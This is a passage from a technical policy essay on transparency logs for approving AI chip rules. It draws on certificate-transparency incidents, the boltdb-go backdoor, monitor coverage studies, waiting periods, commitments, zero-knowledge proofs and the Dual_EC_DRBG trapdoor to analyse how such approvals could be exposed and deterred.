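| Interception of jabber.ru | 18 April 2023 | 16 October 2023 | 181 days | Reading |
| Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 561 days | Reading |
| Backdoored Go module boltdb-go | November 2021 | By 30 January 2025 | About 38 months | Recognition |

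Publication was not the main delay in any of them. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) found that new certificates appeared well within the merge delay, both in the busiest logs and in Censys, a search service that reads them, although Censys was noticeably slower with Cloudflare's logs. Refusing unlogged certificates also gives authorities a strong reason to publish. In February 2026, IdenTrust discovered that it had not logged several test certificates when they failed in browsers. A chip that required an inclusion proof would eliminate the publication delay.

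### Symantec, 2015

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the certificate authority Symantec, signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found it through the logs. At the time Chrome required logging only for extended validation certificates, for which authorities check the applicant's legal identity, and this was one. Google announced the discovery on 18 September and set Chrome to reject the precertificate's key. Symantec explained that the precertificate came from an internal test, and Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk.

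Google reads the logs closely and knows which certificates it has ordered, so four days was probably close to the best anyone could expect in 2015. But the precertificate was valid for only one day, so it had expired about three days before the announcement. An attacker with a working certificate of the same kind could have finished an attack by then.

The logs were more useful for finding out how far the problem went. Symantec first reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Its first report had covered less than 1% of the eventual total of 2,645.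 DigiNotar's false audit had gone unchallenged for weeks because outsiders had no such record to check it against.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. It also asked for an outside audit and an explanation of why Symantec had missed the certificates that Google found. Sleevi argued that logging the ordinary certificates too might have exposed the problem sooner. More faults followed, and during 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old systems.

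### Entries that nobody was reading

On 16 October 2023 an administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, saw a warning that a certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was current. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that somebody had placed a machine between the users and the service's servers, which were at two hosting companies in Germany. The machine decrypted traffic using its own certificates and passed it on, and whoever ran it had failed to renew one of those certificates.

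The investigators then searched the certificate logs and found six certificates from Let's Encrypt that jabber.ru had never ordered. The interceptor controlled the network path to the servers, which was presumably enough to pass Let's Encrypt's automated test. A network scan confirmed interception from 21 July, but it may have begun in April. During that time the interceptor could read and change messages, download users' contact lists and stored history, and send messages from their accounts.

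The earliest of these certificates had existed for 181 days. The administrators would have needed only minutes to recognize them, because they knew which certificates their own software had ordered. ValdikSS notes that a monitoring service such as Cert Spotter could have revealed the attack from the first day. The interception stopped soon after the investigators began testing the network and contacted the hosting companies on 18 October.

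Cloudflare took three times as long as jabber.ru to detect unauthorized certificates, although it had far more resources and offers customers a service that warns them about such certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for translating web addresses into network locations. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) attributes the delay to three failures in the company's own monitoring. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had no adequate filter for the many legitimate certificates issued in its name, so staff couldn't keep up with reviewing them by hand. And because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

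Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before anyone complained, five of them within about half an hour of issue. Its staff apparently noticed that something was wrong, yet Cloudflare did not learn of it. Once outsiders took an interest, events moved quickly:

1. On 1 September 2025 somebody posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News.
2. On 2 September and early on 3 September, Cloudflare received two private reports through its programme for security researchers. Staff misjudged both.
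3. At 10:59 on 3 September, Cloudflare's team picked up a public report, Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), which listed three certificates that were still valid.
4. At 21:27, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates.
5. At 06:33 the next morning, Fina revoked the last one.

The response took less than a day, but the log entries had gone unread for 18 months. Other readers of Zhang's report soon found more faulty certificates that had also been public: one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and others that contained private network addresses or names with spaces.

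Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates came from internal tests and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare can't verify this, but it found no evidence of an attack. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not, and most software that would rely on a certificate for 1.1.1.1 doesn't require logging. Leaving the certificates out of the logs wouldn't have made them less usable in that software, so Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one".

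### An entry that looked normal

Go programmers get most modules through a mirror run by Google, which saves a copy of each version the first time someone requests it. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, explains how an attacker used this to hide a backdoor:

1. The attacker published a module called boltdb-go/bolt, hoping that people would mistake it for boltdb/bolt, a popular database on which 8,367 other packages depend.
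2. In November 2021 the mirror saved the attacker's version 1.3.1. The code contained a backdoor that connected to a remote server and ran whatever commands it received.
3. The attacker changed the version label on the code-hosting site GitHub so that it pointed to clean code.
4. Developers who inspected the module on GitHub saw the clean code, while those who installed it received the saved copy with the backdoor.

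Go's checksum database held the hash of the backdoored version, so the log was accurate throughout. Comparing the code on GitHub with the logged hash would have revealed a mismatch, but nobody had a particular reason to do so. The attacker owned the module's name, and the developers of the real BoltDB would have missed this entry even if they had watched every entry under their own name.

Boychenko's employer, Socket, sells a scanner that examines the code people install, and credits it with flagging the module. According to Snyk, another security company, Socket reported the module to GitHub and Google on 30 January 2025. The mirror was still serving it when Boychenko published on 4 February. Snyk also claims that the backdoor affected thousands of organisations, but that needs better evidence. Boychenko doesn't say how many times the module was installed, and the large numbers in his account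 are for the genuine BoltDB.

A harmful specification for AI chips would resemble boltdb-go more than a false certificate, because its log entry could be accurate and properly signed. Reading the log faster would help little if readers couldn't see what was wrong with the specification.

### What monitoring services miss

Few organisations can read certificate logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs was adding about 28 gigabytes a day in 2018. Domain owners therefore rely on monitoring services, and they do not see any certificate that their service fails to return.

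Li and colleagues tested five such services. They first obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and searched each service for them. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours of submission. The fifth, run by Facebook, still lacked 21 of them about four weeks later.

The main experiment used the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 chosen at random from the top million. Nobody had a complete list of these sites' certificates, so Li and colleagues combined the results from all five services and counted how many each one lacked. These are the results for the 1,000 most popular sites in October 2018.

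| Service | Certificates missing | Domains with incomplete results |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 |

SSLMate lacked almost half the certificates but had complete results for about five in six of the domains, so most of its gaps must have been in a few domains with enormous numbers of certificates. SSLMate's founder, Ayer, offered an explanation in *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion that Kimura opened in 2023 about the study's later journal version (Li, Lin et al., 2021). He said the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results, counted certificates that no browser would accept, and sometimes failed to match precertificates to final certificates. He added that they hadn't asked for the paid arrangement required to search the largest domains. When he pressed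 them in 2019, he said, they couldn't name one browser-acceptable certificate that SSLMate had really missed.

Ayer has a commercial interest in the answer, but his objections are specific, and he offered to release the correspondence. His objections make the 47.1% figure a poor guide to what a paying customer would miss. They don't explain Facebook's result in the test with known certificates, which didn't depend on combining services, or what the other four services missed in the larger experiment.

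In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed six services for 52 days in early 2020, using 4,000 random domains. They repeat the range of 12.6% to 52.3% as if it applied to all 6,000 earlier domains, though it covers only the popular ones. They also looked for causes, which was their own contribution, and found 14 possible flaws in design or operation. For example, the search service of the authority Entrust was case-sensitive, so if an attacker had requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", a search for the ordinary spelling would not have returned it.

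The study also estimated that a new certificate might take two days to appear in Google's and SSLMate's services, three in Facebook's, six in crt.sh, 15 in Censys and 34 in Entrust. It excluded certificates that only one or two services returned, on the assumption that they were probably irrelevant. This would also exclude a false certificate that only the best service had found, so the study may understate some gaps. Both sets of measurements are more than six years old, and Google has since suspended its search service.

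A log of AI approvals would be small enough for readers to download in full, so they would not need a search service.

### Removing the false alarms

Cloudflare's experience shows that a complete feed is not enough if nearly every entry in it is legitimate. Go developers have the same difficulty. Source Spotter, a free service from SSLMate, lists every version of a developer's modules that appears in the checksum database. Since almost all of them are genuine, a developer who gets an alert for each soon stops paying attention. Ayer (2026), in *sourcespotter-authorize*, presents a small program that removes the expected entries:

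1. The developer generates a key pair and adds a hash of the public key to the address of the feed.
2. For each release, the program computes the module's hash from the developer's own copy of the code, then signs the name, version and hash.
3. Source Spotter verifies the signature and drops the matching entry from the feed.
4. Any version left in the feed is one that the developer did not authorise.

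An attacker who has taken over the developer's GitHub account would also need this key to publish a version without raising an alarm. The key is easy to replace because people who install the module never need to know about it. Ayer points out that the method detects attacks but does not prevent them. But Go installs the oldest version that meets a project's requirements, so a developer has some time to react before most users receive a malicious release.

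Each approver of AI chip rules could do the same by signing a private list of the approvals it meant to make and automatically comparing it with the log. This check would find an unexpected licence among four million within minutes. It would reveal the use of a stolen key, but not a harmful entry that an approver made deliberately or that a committee approved because it misunderstood its own rule.

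### When exposure deters

The simplest way to test Syta and colleagues' claim about deterrence is to compare what an actor expects to gain and lose. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss on exposure and *p* the probability of exposure, the actor holds back when *p* × *L* > *G*. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, the probability of exposure must be above 10/50, or 20%, to deter the actor.

Even a service that missed half of all certificates would meet this low bar, as long as the owner used it and the attacker couldn't choose which certificates it missed. Sun and colleagues' example of mixed capitals shows how an attacker might choose them.

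The loss can also be large. Symantec gave up its certificate business, and DigiNotar went bankrupt. Other losses are less severe. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Entrust certificates issued after November 2024, over doubts about its compliance with security standards, and that Entrust arranged to keep supplying trusted certificates through another authority, SSL.com. If such an arrangement halved the loss in the example to 25, the required probability would double to 40%.

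The inequality assumes that the actor who gains is also the one who loses. DigiNotar collapsed, but the intruder who had used its systems did not own the company. Such an intruder's *L* may be close to zero, and then *p* × *L* cannot exceed *G*, however likely exposure is.

Governments can also leave others to bear the consequences of exposure. ValdikSS suspects that German police obtained an order requiring the hosting companies to intercept jabber.ru, and considers a break-in at both companies much less likely. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that neither the companies nor Germany's domestic intelligence agency had replied to its questions, so the suspicion remains unconfirmed. Whoever was responsible left six certificates for jabber.ru and its sister domain in public logs, all signed by Let's Encrypt. Nobody could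 tell from the logs who had requested them, and exposure ended an operation that had already run for at least three months.

An authority that a government orders to sign must also weigh the penalties for refusing. Suppose fines and prosecutions for refusing would do it 60 units of harm, and exposure would do it 50. It would sign even if exposure were certain. A log could still deter the government that gave the order, but only if exposure would hurt that government, for instance by provoking a rival state.

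| Actor | Gain | Own loss if exposed | Probability of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority acting for itself | 10 | 50 | Above 20% |
| Authority that can trade through a partner afterwards | 10 | 25 | Above 40% |
| State seeking a large advantage from a secret approval | 40 | 50 | Above 80% |
| Authority that avoids a penalty of 60 by signing | 60 | 50 | No probability is enough |
| Thief | 10 | 0 | No probability is enough |

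The timing of exposure matters because an actor may secure some of its gain before anyone notices. Let *f* be the share already secured when exposure comes. The actor holds back when *p* × (*L* + (1 − *f*) × *G*) > *G*. With the first row's numbers, the required probability is 16.7% if exposure comes before any gain is secured and 20% if it comes after all of it is. Early detection therefore adds little deterrence for an authority with a reputation to lose. For a thief with no reputation to lose, the expected gain is *G* × (1 − *p* × (1 − *f*)), so exposure reduces it only if it comes before the whole gain is secured.

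Exposure could easily come too late to undo the effects of a secretly approved AI training run. If the approval let a developer train a forbidden model for three months, the developer would then have the finished model and could copy it anywhere. Exposure after 181 days, as with jabber.ru, would come about three months after training ended.

Deterrence also requires that someone know they are doing wrong. Symantec and Fina both attributed their certificates to internal testing, and if that is true, nobody weighed the risk of exposure. Cases like these can't show how often deterrence works, because an authority that decides against signing a false certificate leaves no record of the decision.

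### Making devices wait

Since exposure won't deter a thief, designers could try to make sure it comes before the thief gains anything. They could require a waiting period, so that devices accept an approval only after it has been in the log for a set number of days. Package managers have begun to adopt a version of this called a dependency cooldown, in which they ignore new releases until they have been public for a while. Ayer expects cooldowns in Go and thinks they will make it easier to respond in time.

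An AI chip could enforce a 30-day wait with the timestamps that witnesses put on their cosignatures:

1. The approvers log a new specification, and witnesses cosign a checkpoint that includes it.
2. Anyone who finds a fault during the next 30 days tells the approvers, and an agreed number of them can log an objection.
3. After 30 days, witnesses cosign a newer checkpoint.
4. The chip receives the specification, both checkpoints, an inclusion proof for the older one and a consistency proof between the two.
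5. The chip accepts the specification if the timestamps are at least 30 days apart and nobody has logged a valid objection.

The difficult part is checking that no objection has been logged, because a plain log has no short proof that an entry is absent. One solution is a separate log for objections. It would be small enough for the chip to download in full. To shorten the wait, an attacker would have to get enough witnesses to sign a false date.

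The right waiting period depends on how long people take to recognise a harmful approval. Suppose they take 30 days on average and the chance of recognition is the same every day. Recognition times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share recognised within *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/30). People would recognise 37% of harmful approvals within 14 days and 95% within 90 days.

The constant daily chance of recognising a fault is assumed for convenience. People tend to read log entries when they are new, so a fault missed in the first week may go unnoticed for years. In the last column, half the faults take an average of five days to recognise and the other half take an average of 55, which keeps the overall average at 30.

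| Waiting period | Caught with a constant daily chance | Caught with a mixture of easy and hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 44% |
| 14 days | 37% | 58% |
| 30 days | 63% | 71% |
| 90 days | 95% | 90% |

Under the mixture, a short wait catches more than the simple formula predicts, and a long wait catches slightly less. Neither would have caught boltdb-go, which went unrecognised for about 38 months. If the average were 181 days, a 90-day wait would catch only 39% of cases.

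The chance of detection could also deter the thief. If the daily chance is constant and the thief gains 10 from any approval that survives the wait, the expected gain falls to 6.3 after 14 days and 0.5 after 90. If stealing the keys cost the equivalent of 2, the theft would stop being worthwhile at a wait of about 48 days.

A waiting period removes one source of warnings. The DigiNotar attack and the jabber.ru interception came to light because users ran into the false certificates. While every device is waiting, a harmful approval does no damage, so no victims complain and only people who read the log entry can find the fault. Faults could then take longer to recognize than they do today, and the approvers might have to pay for reviewers.

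Waiting periods do the most harm when a repair is urgent. If engineers discover that a proof checker accepts false proofs, a 30-day wait gives attackers another month to exploit the flaw. If such a flaw turned up once every two years, a 14-day wait would leave chips exposed for an average of seven days a year, and a 90-day wait for 45. Long waits would also be impractical for flexHEG updates that last only one to three months, because the approvers would need to log each update before the previous one had taken effect.

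Some repairs don't have to wait, because they can't permit anything new. If a new specification comes with a proof that every program satisfying it also satisfies the old one, the chip could apply it at once. The chip could also start using a corrected checker at once if it kept running the old one and required both to accept each proof. A malicious checker would then gain its signers nothing during the wait, because the old checker would still reject everything it rejected before.

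But a rule that only forbids things can also be abused. Someone with enough stolen keys could log a specification that no program satisfies and stop every chip the same day, and approvers could suddenly restrict a rival's type of chip. Repairs that loosen a rule would still face the full delay. If a faulty checker began rejecting valid proofs, the work it blocked would stay blocked until the delay ended, unless the approvers kept a faster route for emergencies, which a thief with their keys could also use.

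## Logging approvals whose contents must stay secret

A waiting period gives people time to read an approval before chips act on it, but some approvals would do damage if everyone could read them. Suppose engineers discover that the approved proof checker accepts certain false proofs. If the corrected version is public, anyone can compare it with the old one, work out the flaw, and exploit it on chips that haven't been updated. An approval for one company's workload might contain trade secrets, such as the design of a model. Governments might also want to classify the rules by which chips detect hidden training runs. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) notes that regulators who disclose their algorithmic tools risk making them easy to circumvent.

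Approvers could still log such approvals in a form that hides the text. How much outsiders can then check depends on the method.

### Commitments

A commitment fixes a text without revealing it. The approvers pick a long random string, called a salt, and log *c* = H(text ‖ salt). Nobody can feasibly recover the text from *c*, and the approvers can't later pass off a different text as the original. To open the commitment, they publish the text and the salt so that anyone can recompute the hash.

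Without the salt, outsiders could find the secret text by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the logged hash. Suppose the text is a parameter file in which only the cap on operations is unknown, and the cap lies between 10^25 and 10^28 and has three significant figures. A laptop could hash all 2,700 possible files in well under a second. With a 256-bit salt, a guesser would also have to find the salt.

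A hash hides the text only from people with limited computing power. A Pedersen commitment, which is built on the kind of mathematical group that CoSi uses, hides it even from someone with unlimited computing power. However, someone with a powerful enough computer could open a Pedersen commitment to a false text. A log is meant to hold signers to what they signed, so a hash is probably the better choice for approvals.

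Suppose the approvers log a secret repair to the proof checker on 1 March. The entry contains the checker's version number (13), an expiry date, the approvers' signatures and the commitment *c*. The chip receives the code and the salt, encrypted to a key inside its enclosure so that the data centre's operator can't compare the versions. It then recomputes *c*, checks the inclusion proof and installs the code.

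Outsiders can tell that the approvers replaced the checker, when they did it and how many times they had done it before. An approver that signed nothing that day can see that somebody has used its key, as with Sigsum's hash-only entries. But outsiders can't rebuild version 13 from its source code, so they can't tell a repair from a checker that accepts every proof.

### The dispute over hidden domain names

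Some companies wanted to keep names such as topsecret.example.com out of Certificate Transparency logs. Their certificate authorities asked for name redaction, which means logging a certificate with part of the name hidden. Messeri's IETF slides, *trans*, list the designs. The first replaced each hidden label with a question mark, as in ?.?.example.com, the next replaced it with its hash, and later ones added a salt.

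A draft by Stradling favoured plain hashes because a domain's owner could hash the labels it knew and see whether a hidden one matched. A stranger could do the same with guesses. Andrew Ayer proposed putting a random salt in the final certificate and keeping it out of the logged precertificate, but the draft left open whether to adopt this. The salt would prevent strangers from checking their guesses, but it would also prevent owners from recognising their own names in the log. Messeri reports that authorities and browser makers were "both unhappy".

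Sleevi set out the Chrome team's options for redaction in *Policy Discussion* (March 2016). He called unlimited redaction "non-viable" because an authority could log a certificate as *.?.com, leaving monitors unable to detect a false one. A compromise would have allowed ?.secret.example.com but not ?.?.example.com. Even ?.example.com worried some domain owners, because it could stand for the company's website or its mail server, which different teams might run. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, suggested letting owners set the policy and request revocation of certificates that hid too much. Nick Lamb, writing as a private individual, preferred no redaction because he expected authorities to abuse any exception and then claim to have misunderstood the rules.

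By May the Chrome team had said in the thread *Name Redaction* (2016) that an SCT for a redacted entry would not count towards its logging requirement. In October, Sleevi's *Announcement* (2016) extended that requirement to all publicly trusted website certificates issued from October 2017, though Chrome did not begin enforcing it until April 2018.

Companies with private names had other choices, and Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) found drawbacks in each:

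- Chrome would not trust a certificate that the authority left out of the logs.
- A certificate from a private authority works only on devices whose owners have installed that authority's root.
- A certificate for *.example.com hides the word "topsecret", but puts many subdomains under one key.

Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* includes the reply that businesses could already turn off Chrome's logging check for particular roots through their own company settings. The last redaction draft, *CT Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017), was due to expire in July 2017. That November, in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, Markham (2017) was still collecting arguments on both sides in response to a proposal to finish the specification.

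Authorities could still leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer accepted browser warnings. According to DigiCert (2026), some customers opted out for branding, privacy or network security. Chrome then changed its rules to require authorities to log every precertificate and final certificate by 15 June 2026. DigiCert removed its opt-out on 1 June and now directs customers who need to keep the names in their certificates secret to private certificates.

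Browser makers could refuse redaction because companies had other ways to keep domain names secret. Approvers of AI chip rules would have no such alternative, since the log is meant to rule out approvals that bypass it. A company may want to hide a domain name for as long as it uses it, but a repair to a checker needs to stay secret only until the old version is out of use.

### Deadlines, and what happens when signers miss them

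American judges already issue secret approvals that are supposed to become public later. When police want a user's data from a technology company, a judge may order the company to supply it, seal the order and forbid the company to tell the user. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. These figures come from Google's voluntary reports, which are among the few public sources on such requests. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts forget their sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order.

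Frankle and colleagues replace the paper sheet with commitments in a public append-only ledger:

1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof, which reveals nothing else, that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the order's signature and the agency's ledger entry before it supplies the data. It then posts a commitment to what it supplied, with a proof that this is only what the order covered.
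4. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the commitment. The judge releases the text and the random string, or refuses and may give a reason.

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap going for about a year. Under the logging scheme, a forged order would have no judge's commitment behind it, so the forger could not produce the proof in step 2. The scheme does not stop an agency and a company from agreeing to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the trial judge, who can ask for the ledger entries when the data becomes evidence. A chip that requires an inclusion proof would not have this gap.

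The fourth step carries no automatic penalty if a judge lets the date pass. The public can see that an order is overdue, but somebody still has to ask for it. MIT CSAIL (2018) quotes Smith as hoping that court administrators would embrace the approach once the proof of concept "becomes reality".

A chip could enforce the deadline itself. Suppose a chip with a licence issued just before 1 March can run version 12 until the end of May. The approvers therefore set 1 June as the date for publishing version 13, which keeps it secret for 92 days. From 1 June, the chip runs version 13 only if it receives an inclusion proof for a log entry containing the code and the salt. The chip has its own copy of both, so it can check that the published code matches what it has been running. If no such entry exists, the chip locks, because going back to version 12 would reopen the flaw.

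Opening a commitment takes no signatures, so any approver who has the text can publish it by the deadline, even if the others want to keep it secret. Any approver can also leak it early. If the approvers could postpone the date whenever they liked, approvals would end up permanently sealed, as has happened in the courts. A reasonable limit might be one postponement, logged publicly and signed by every approver.

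If all the approvers were conspiring, they might accept the lock to keep a harmful checker secret. To prevent this, the approvers could encrypt the code, log it, and split the decryption key among outside trustees. With five trustees and a threshold of three, any three could publish the code on 1 June without the approvers' consent. But any three could also publish it in April, or block publication by refusing to take part. The chip should obtain version 13 by decrypting the logged copy, since approvers could otherwise log an encrypted file of rubbish. The trustees would also need a way to check that their shares combine into the right key.

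A deadline doesn't prevent harm in the meantime. If version 13 accepts every proof, its signers have 92 days to run a forbidden training job.

### Auditors who read the text in private

A panel of auditors could shorten that exposure. Before logging version 13, the approvers show the code to, say, five organisations, which rebuild it, confirm that it changes only what the repair needs, and sign the commitment. As with mirrors, a chip that requires three of the five signatures can tolerate two dishonest auditors.

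Outsiders have to trust the panel's result. Witnesses check a calculation that any of them could repeat in public, but outsiders cannot criticise an auditor's judgement of a secret text until somebody opens the commitment. A deadline for opening it therefore makes a panel more credible, because each auditor knows that outsiders will eventually see the code it signed.

Larger panels of auditors are more likely to leak the text. If each auditor independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 9.6% with five auditors and 18.3% with ten.

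Who the auditors are matters as much as how many there are. Smith describes secret review of surveillance orders in which nobody has a reason to object. The target doesn't know about the order, companies find it cheaper to comply, and agencies that lose before a judge seldom appeal because they fear creating a precedent. Judges who issue these orders therefore have "literally no appellate guidance". Auditors whom the approvers choose and pay could likewise fail to object. Rival states could each appoint an auditor, which works for a repair that protects all of them, but a state would be unlikely to show its rivals a classified rule for detecting their hidden training runs.

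### Proving that a hidden text obeys a public rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. For a hidden approval, the commitment *c* and a rule are public. The approver proves that it knows a text and a salt that together hash to *c*, and that the text satisfies the rule. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing verification.

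The rule first has to become arithmetic. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows one translation, intended for the actions of AI agents, in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "*a* is below a limit" becomes 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't.
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their two values, which is zero only if both are zero.
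- "At least one holds" becomes their product.

Suppose a public rule requires a hidden parameter file to last less than 91 days and to keep the number of signers at five. A file that lasts 60 days meets the time limit, so the first term of its score is 0. With five signers it scores 0 + (5 − 5)² = 0 and passes, but with seven it scores 0 + (7 − 5)² = 4 and fails. The proof shows that the hidden values make the total zero.

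Frankle and colleagues measured simple proofs of this kind on a computer with 16 processor cores, using texts of 16 to 1,232 bytes. Each proof was 287 bytes long.

| What the proof shows | Key needed to verify | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Its maker knows the text behind a commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments hide the same text | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment hides the same text as one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
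| A commitment hides the same text as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

Making a proof took a few seconds to a couple of minutes and needed a separate key of up to hundreds of megabytes, which is manageable for a few approvals a year. Generating the keys requires random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions contribute randomness, which makes the keys safe if at least one of them destroys its share. Rival approvers could each contribute, so every state would need to trust only itself.

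For the secret repair, a useful rule would be that version 13 accepts no proof that version 12 rejects. This rule covers infinitely many possible proofs, so testing examples can't establish that it holds. The approvers would need a formal proof about the two programs, and the zero-knowledge proof would show that a proof checker accepts that formal proof. They couldn't use version 12 for the zero-knowledge proof, because its flaw might let a false proof through. The tests by Frankle and colleagues give little idea of how much computation this would take, since they only compared short texts and didn't involve proving anything about what a program does.

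The rule would also allow a version 13 that rejected every proof, which would stop all work. Similarly, if a public rule forbade hidden detection rules from naming any country, the approvers could still write a hidden rule that blocks a type of chip only one country uses. Gabbay points out that such a certificate does not show that the specification is the right one.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) goes further and keeps the law secret too. Its scheme lets the public verify that secret records follow the law, and it prevents officials from backdating records. Officials who had to commit to a law in advance couldn't invent one afterwards to fit what they had done. But the public would learn only that the records follow some law, and any record would pass an audit if that law permitted everything.

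### What timing and volume give away

An attacker who watches the log learns something from each hidden entry. If the approvers normally release a new checker every January and July, an entry on 1 March suggests that version 12 has a flaw worth looking for. Frankle and colleagues note that a criminal gang in a low-crime area might change its behaviour after learning only that the local judge had approved some surveillance. They propose letting each judge sign as an unnamed member of a larger group. Approvers could copy this only in part, because a chip that needs every approver's signature reveals who signed.

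A proof that a request matches a particular order itself reveals which judge authorised the request and when. Proving only that the request matches one of 1,000 recent orders makes this harder to determine, but requires the larger keys in the table. The proof also reveals the length of the hidden text unless the prover pads every text to the same size.

Approvers could hide the timing of their approvals by logging a commitment every Monday, whether or not they had anything to approve. With three real approvals a year, 49 of the 52 entries would be empty. Outsiders could then no longer tell how many approvals there had been, which was the only thing they could reliably learn from the commitments, until the deadlines arrived and the approvers opened the empty entries.

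With licences, by contrast, the number is itself sensitive. If a state logs one hidden licence per chip every three months, 50,000 entries in a quarter reveal that it has 50,000 chips. Publishing only a total across states would protect that figure. In a system designed by Frankle and colleagues, each judge splits a number into twelve random shares and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts, which compute the total together. Any eleven shares reveal nothing about the judge's figure. With 1,000 simulated judges, the courts' part took less than 20 seconds, whereas 300 judges computing a total directly among themselves took nearly eight minutes. The method assumes that judges enter true figures. A state with a secret data centre would leave those chips out, and the total would not reveal the omission.

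### The case against logging hashes

A log of hashes could hide the approvals it was meant to expose. If chips accept any approval that is logged only as a hash, conspirators will mark every harmful one as secret, and outsiders will be able to count the secret approvals but not read them. Waiting periods would become useless because outsiders would have nothing to examine. The Chrome team made this argument against redacted domain names such as *.?.com, and it applies more strongly to specifications, because their text is the only evidence of harm.

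The objection is decisive against a general right to secrecy, but much weaker if a hidden approval can only remove permissions. A chip could enforce that limit without a zero-knowledge proof by requiring both versions to accept each proof until 1 June. The same precaution would let a corrected checker skip the waiting period. The chip would also have to isolate the hidden code from everything else it controls. The signers of a malicious version 13 might still exploit the old flaw, which they know about and have only pretended to repair, but chips would be no worse off than before 1 March.

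A hidden approval could also block legitimate work, but the victims would notice immediately. An operator whose valid proofs began to fail could point to the entry of 1 March and demand that the approvers open it early. Operators could make the same demand about hidden detection rules, and could gradually infer what a rule forbids by submitting different workloads and seeing which ones the chip refuses.

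The chip could refuse any hidden specification, signer list or threshold rule, and could allow only one unopened entry at a time. An approval that a company wants to hide to protect its trade secrets would fail this test, because it permits a workload that the chip would otherwise reject, and under the flexHEG fallback rules it might never expire. The company could avoid needing such an approval by supplying an ordinary proof with its workload, and the design of its model would then stay out of the log.

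## Recognising a harmful approval once it is public

A domain's owner can recognise a false certificate, but nobody has a list of wrong specifications to check against, so a reader who suspects one can usually only argue that it is wrong. A well-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG, part of a US encryption standard that anyone could read. Two researchers showed in 2007 how it could contain a backdoor, but the agency that published the standard did not advise against using Dual_EC_DRBG until 2013.

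### Dual_EC_DRBG

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes encryption standards that governments and companies use around the world. In 2006 it published four methods for generating the random-looking numbers from which computers make secret keys. Anyone who can predict these numbers can work out the keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on American encryption and also intercepts foreign communications.

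Dual_EC keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and uses two published elements, P and Q, of the kind of mathematical group that CoSi uses. Write x(A) for the number that the standard derives from a group element A. Each round has two steps:

1. Replace *s* with x(P^*s*).
2. Output x(Q^*s*) without its first 16 bits.

Whoever chose P and Q could have picked a secret number *d* and set P = Q^*d*. That person could then predict the generator from a single output:

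1. Try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits to recover Q^*s*. A little more output shows which guess is right.
2. Compute (Q^*s*)^*d*, which equals P^*s* because P is Q^*d*.
3. Compute x(P^*s*), which is the generator's next state.

According to Project Bullrun's web page *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of the generator's output are enough for an attacker to predict later output if they know *d*, the secret number relating the standard's points P and Q. Nobody knows a practical way to find *d* from P and Q, so readers of the standard could show that a trapdoor was possible, but not that anyone had the secret number.

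NIST later asked seven outside experts what had gone wrong. Their reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The table is based on these reports, and its patent details come from Project Bullrun.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
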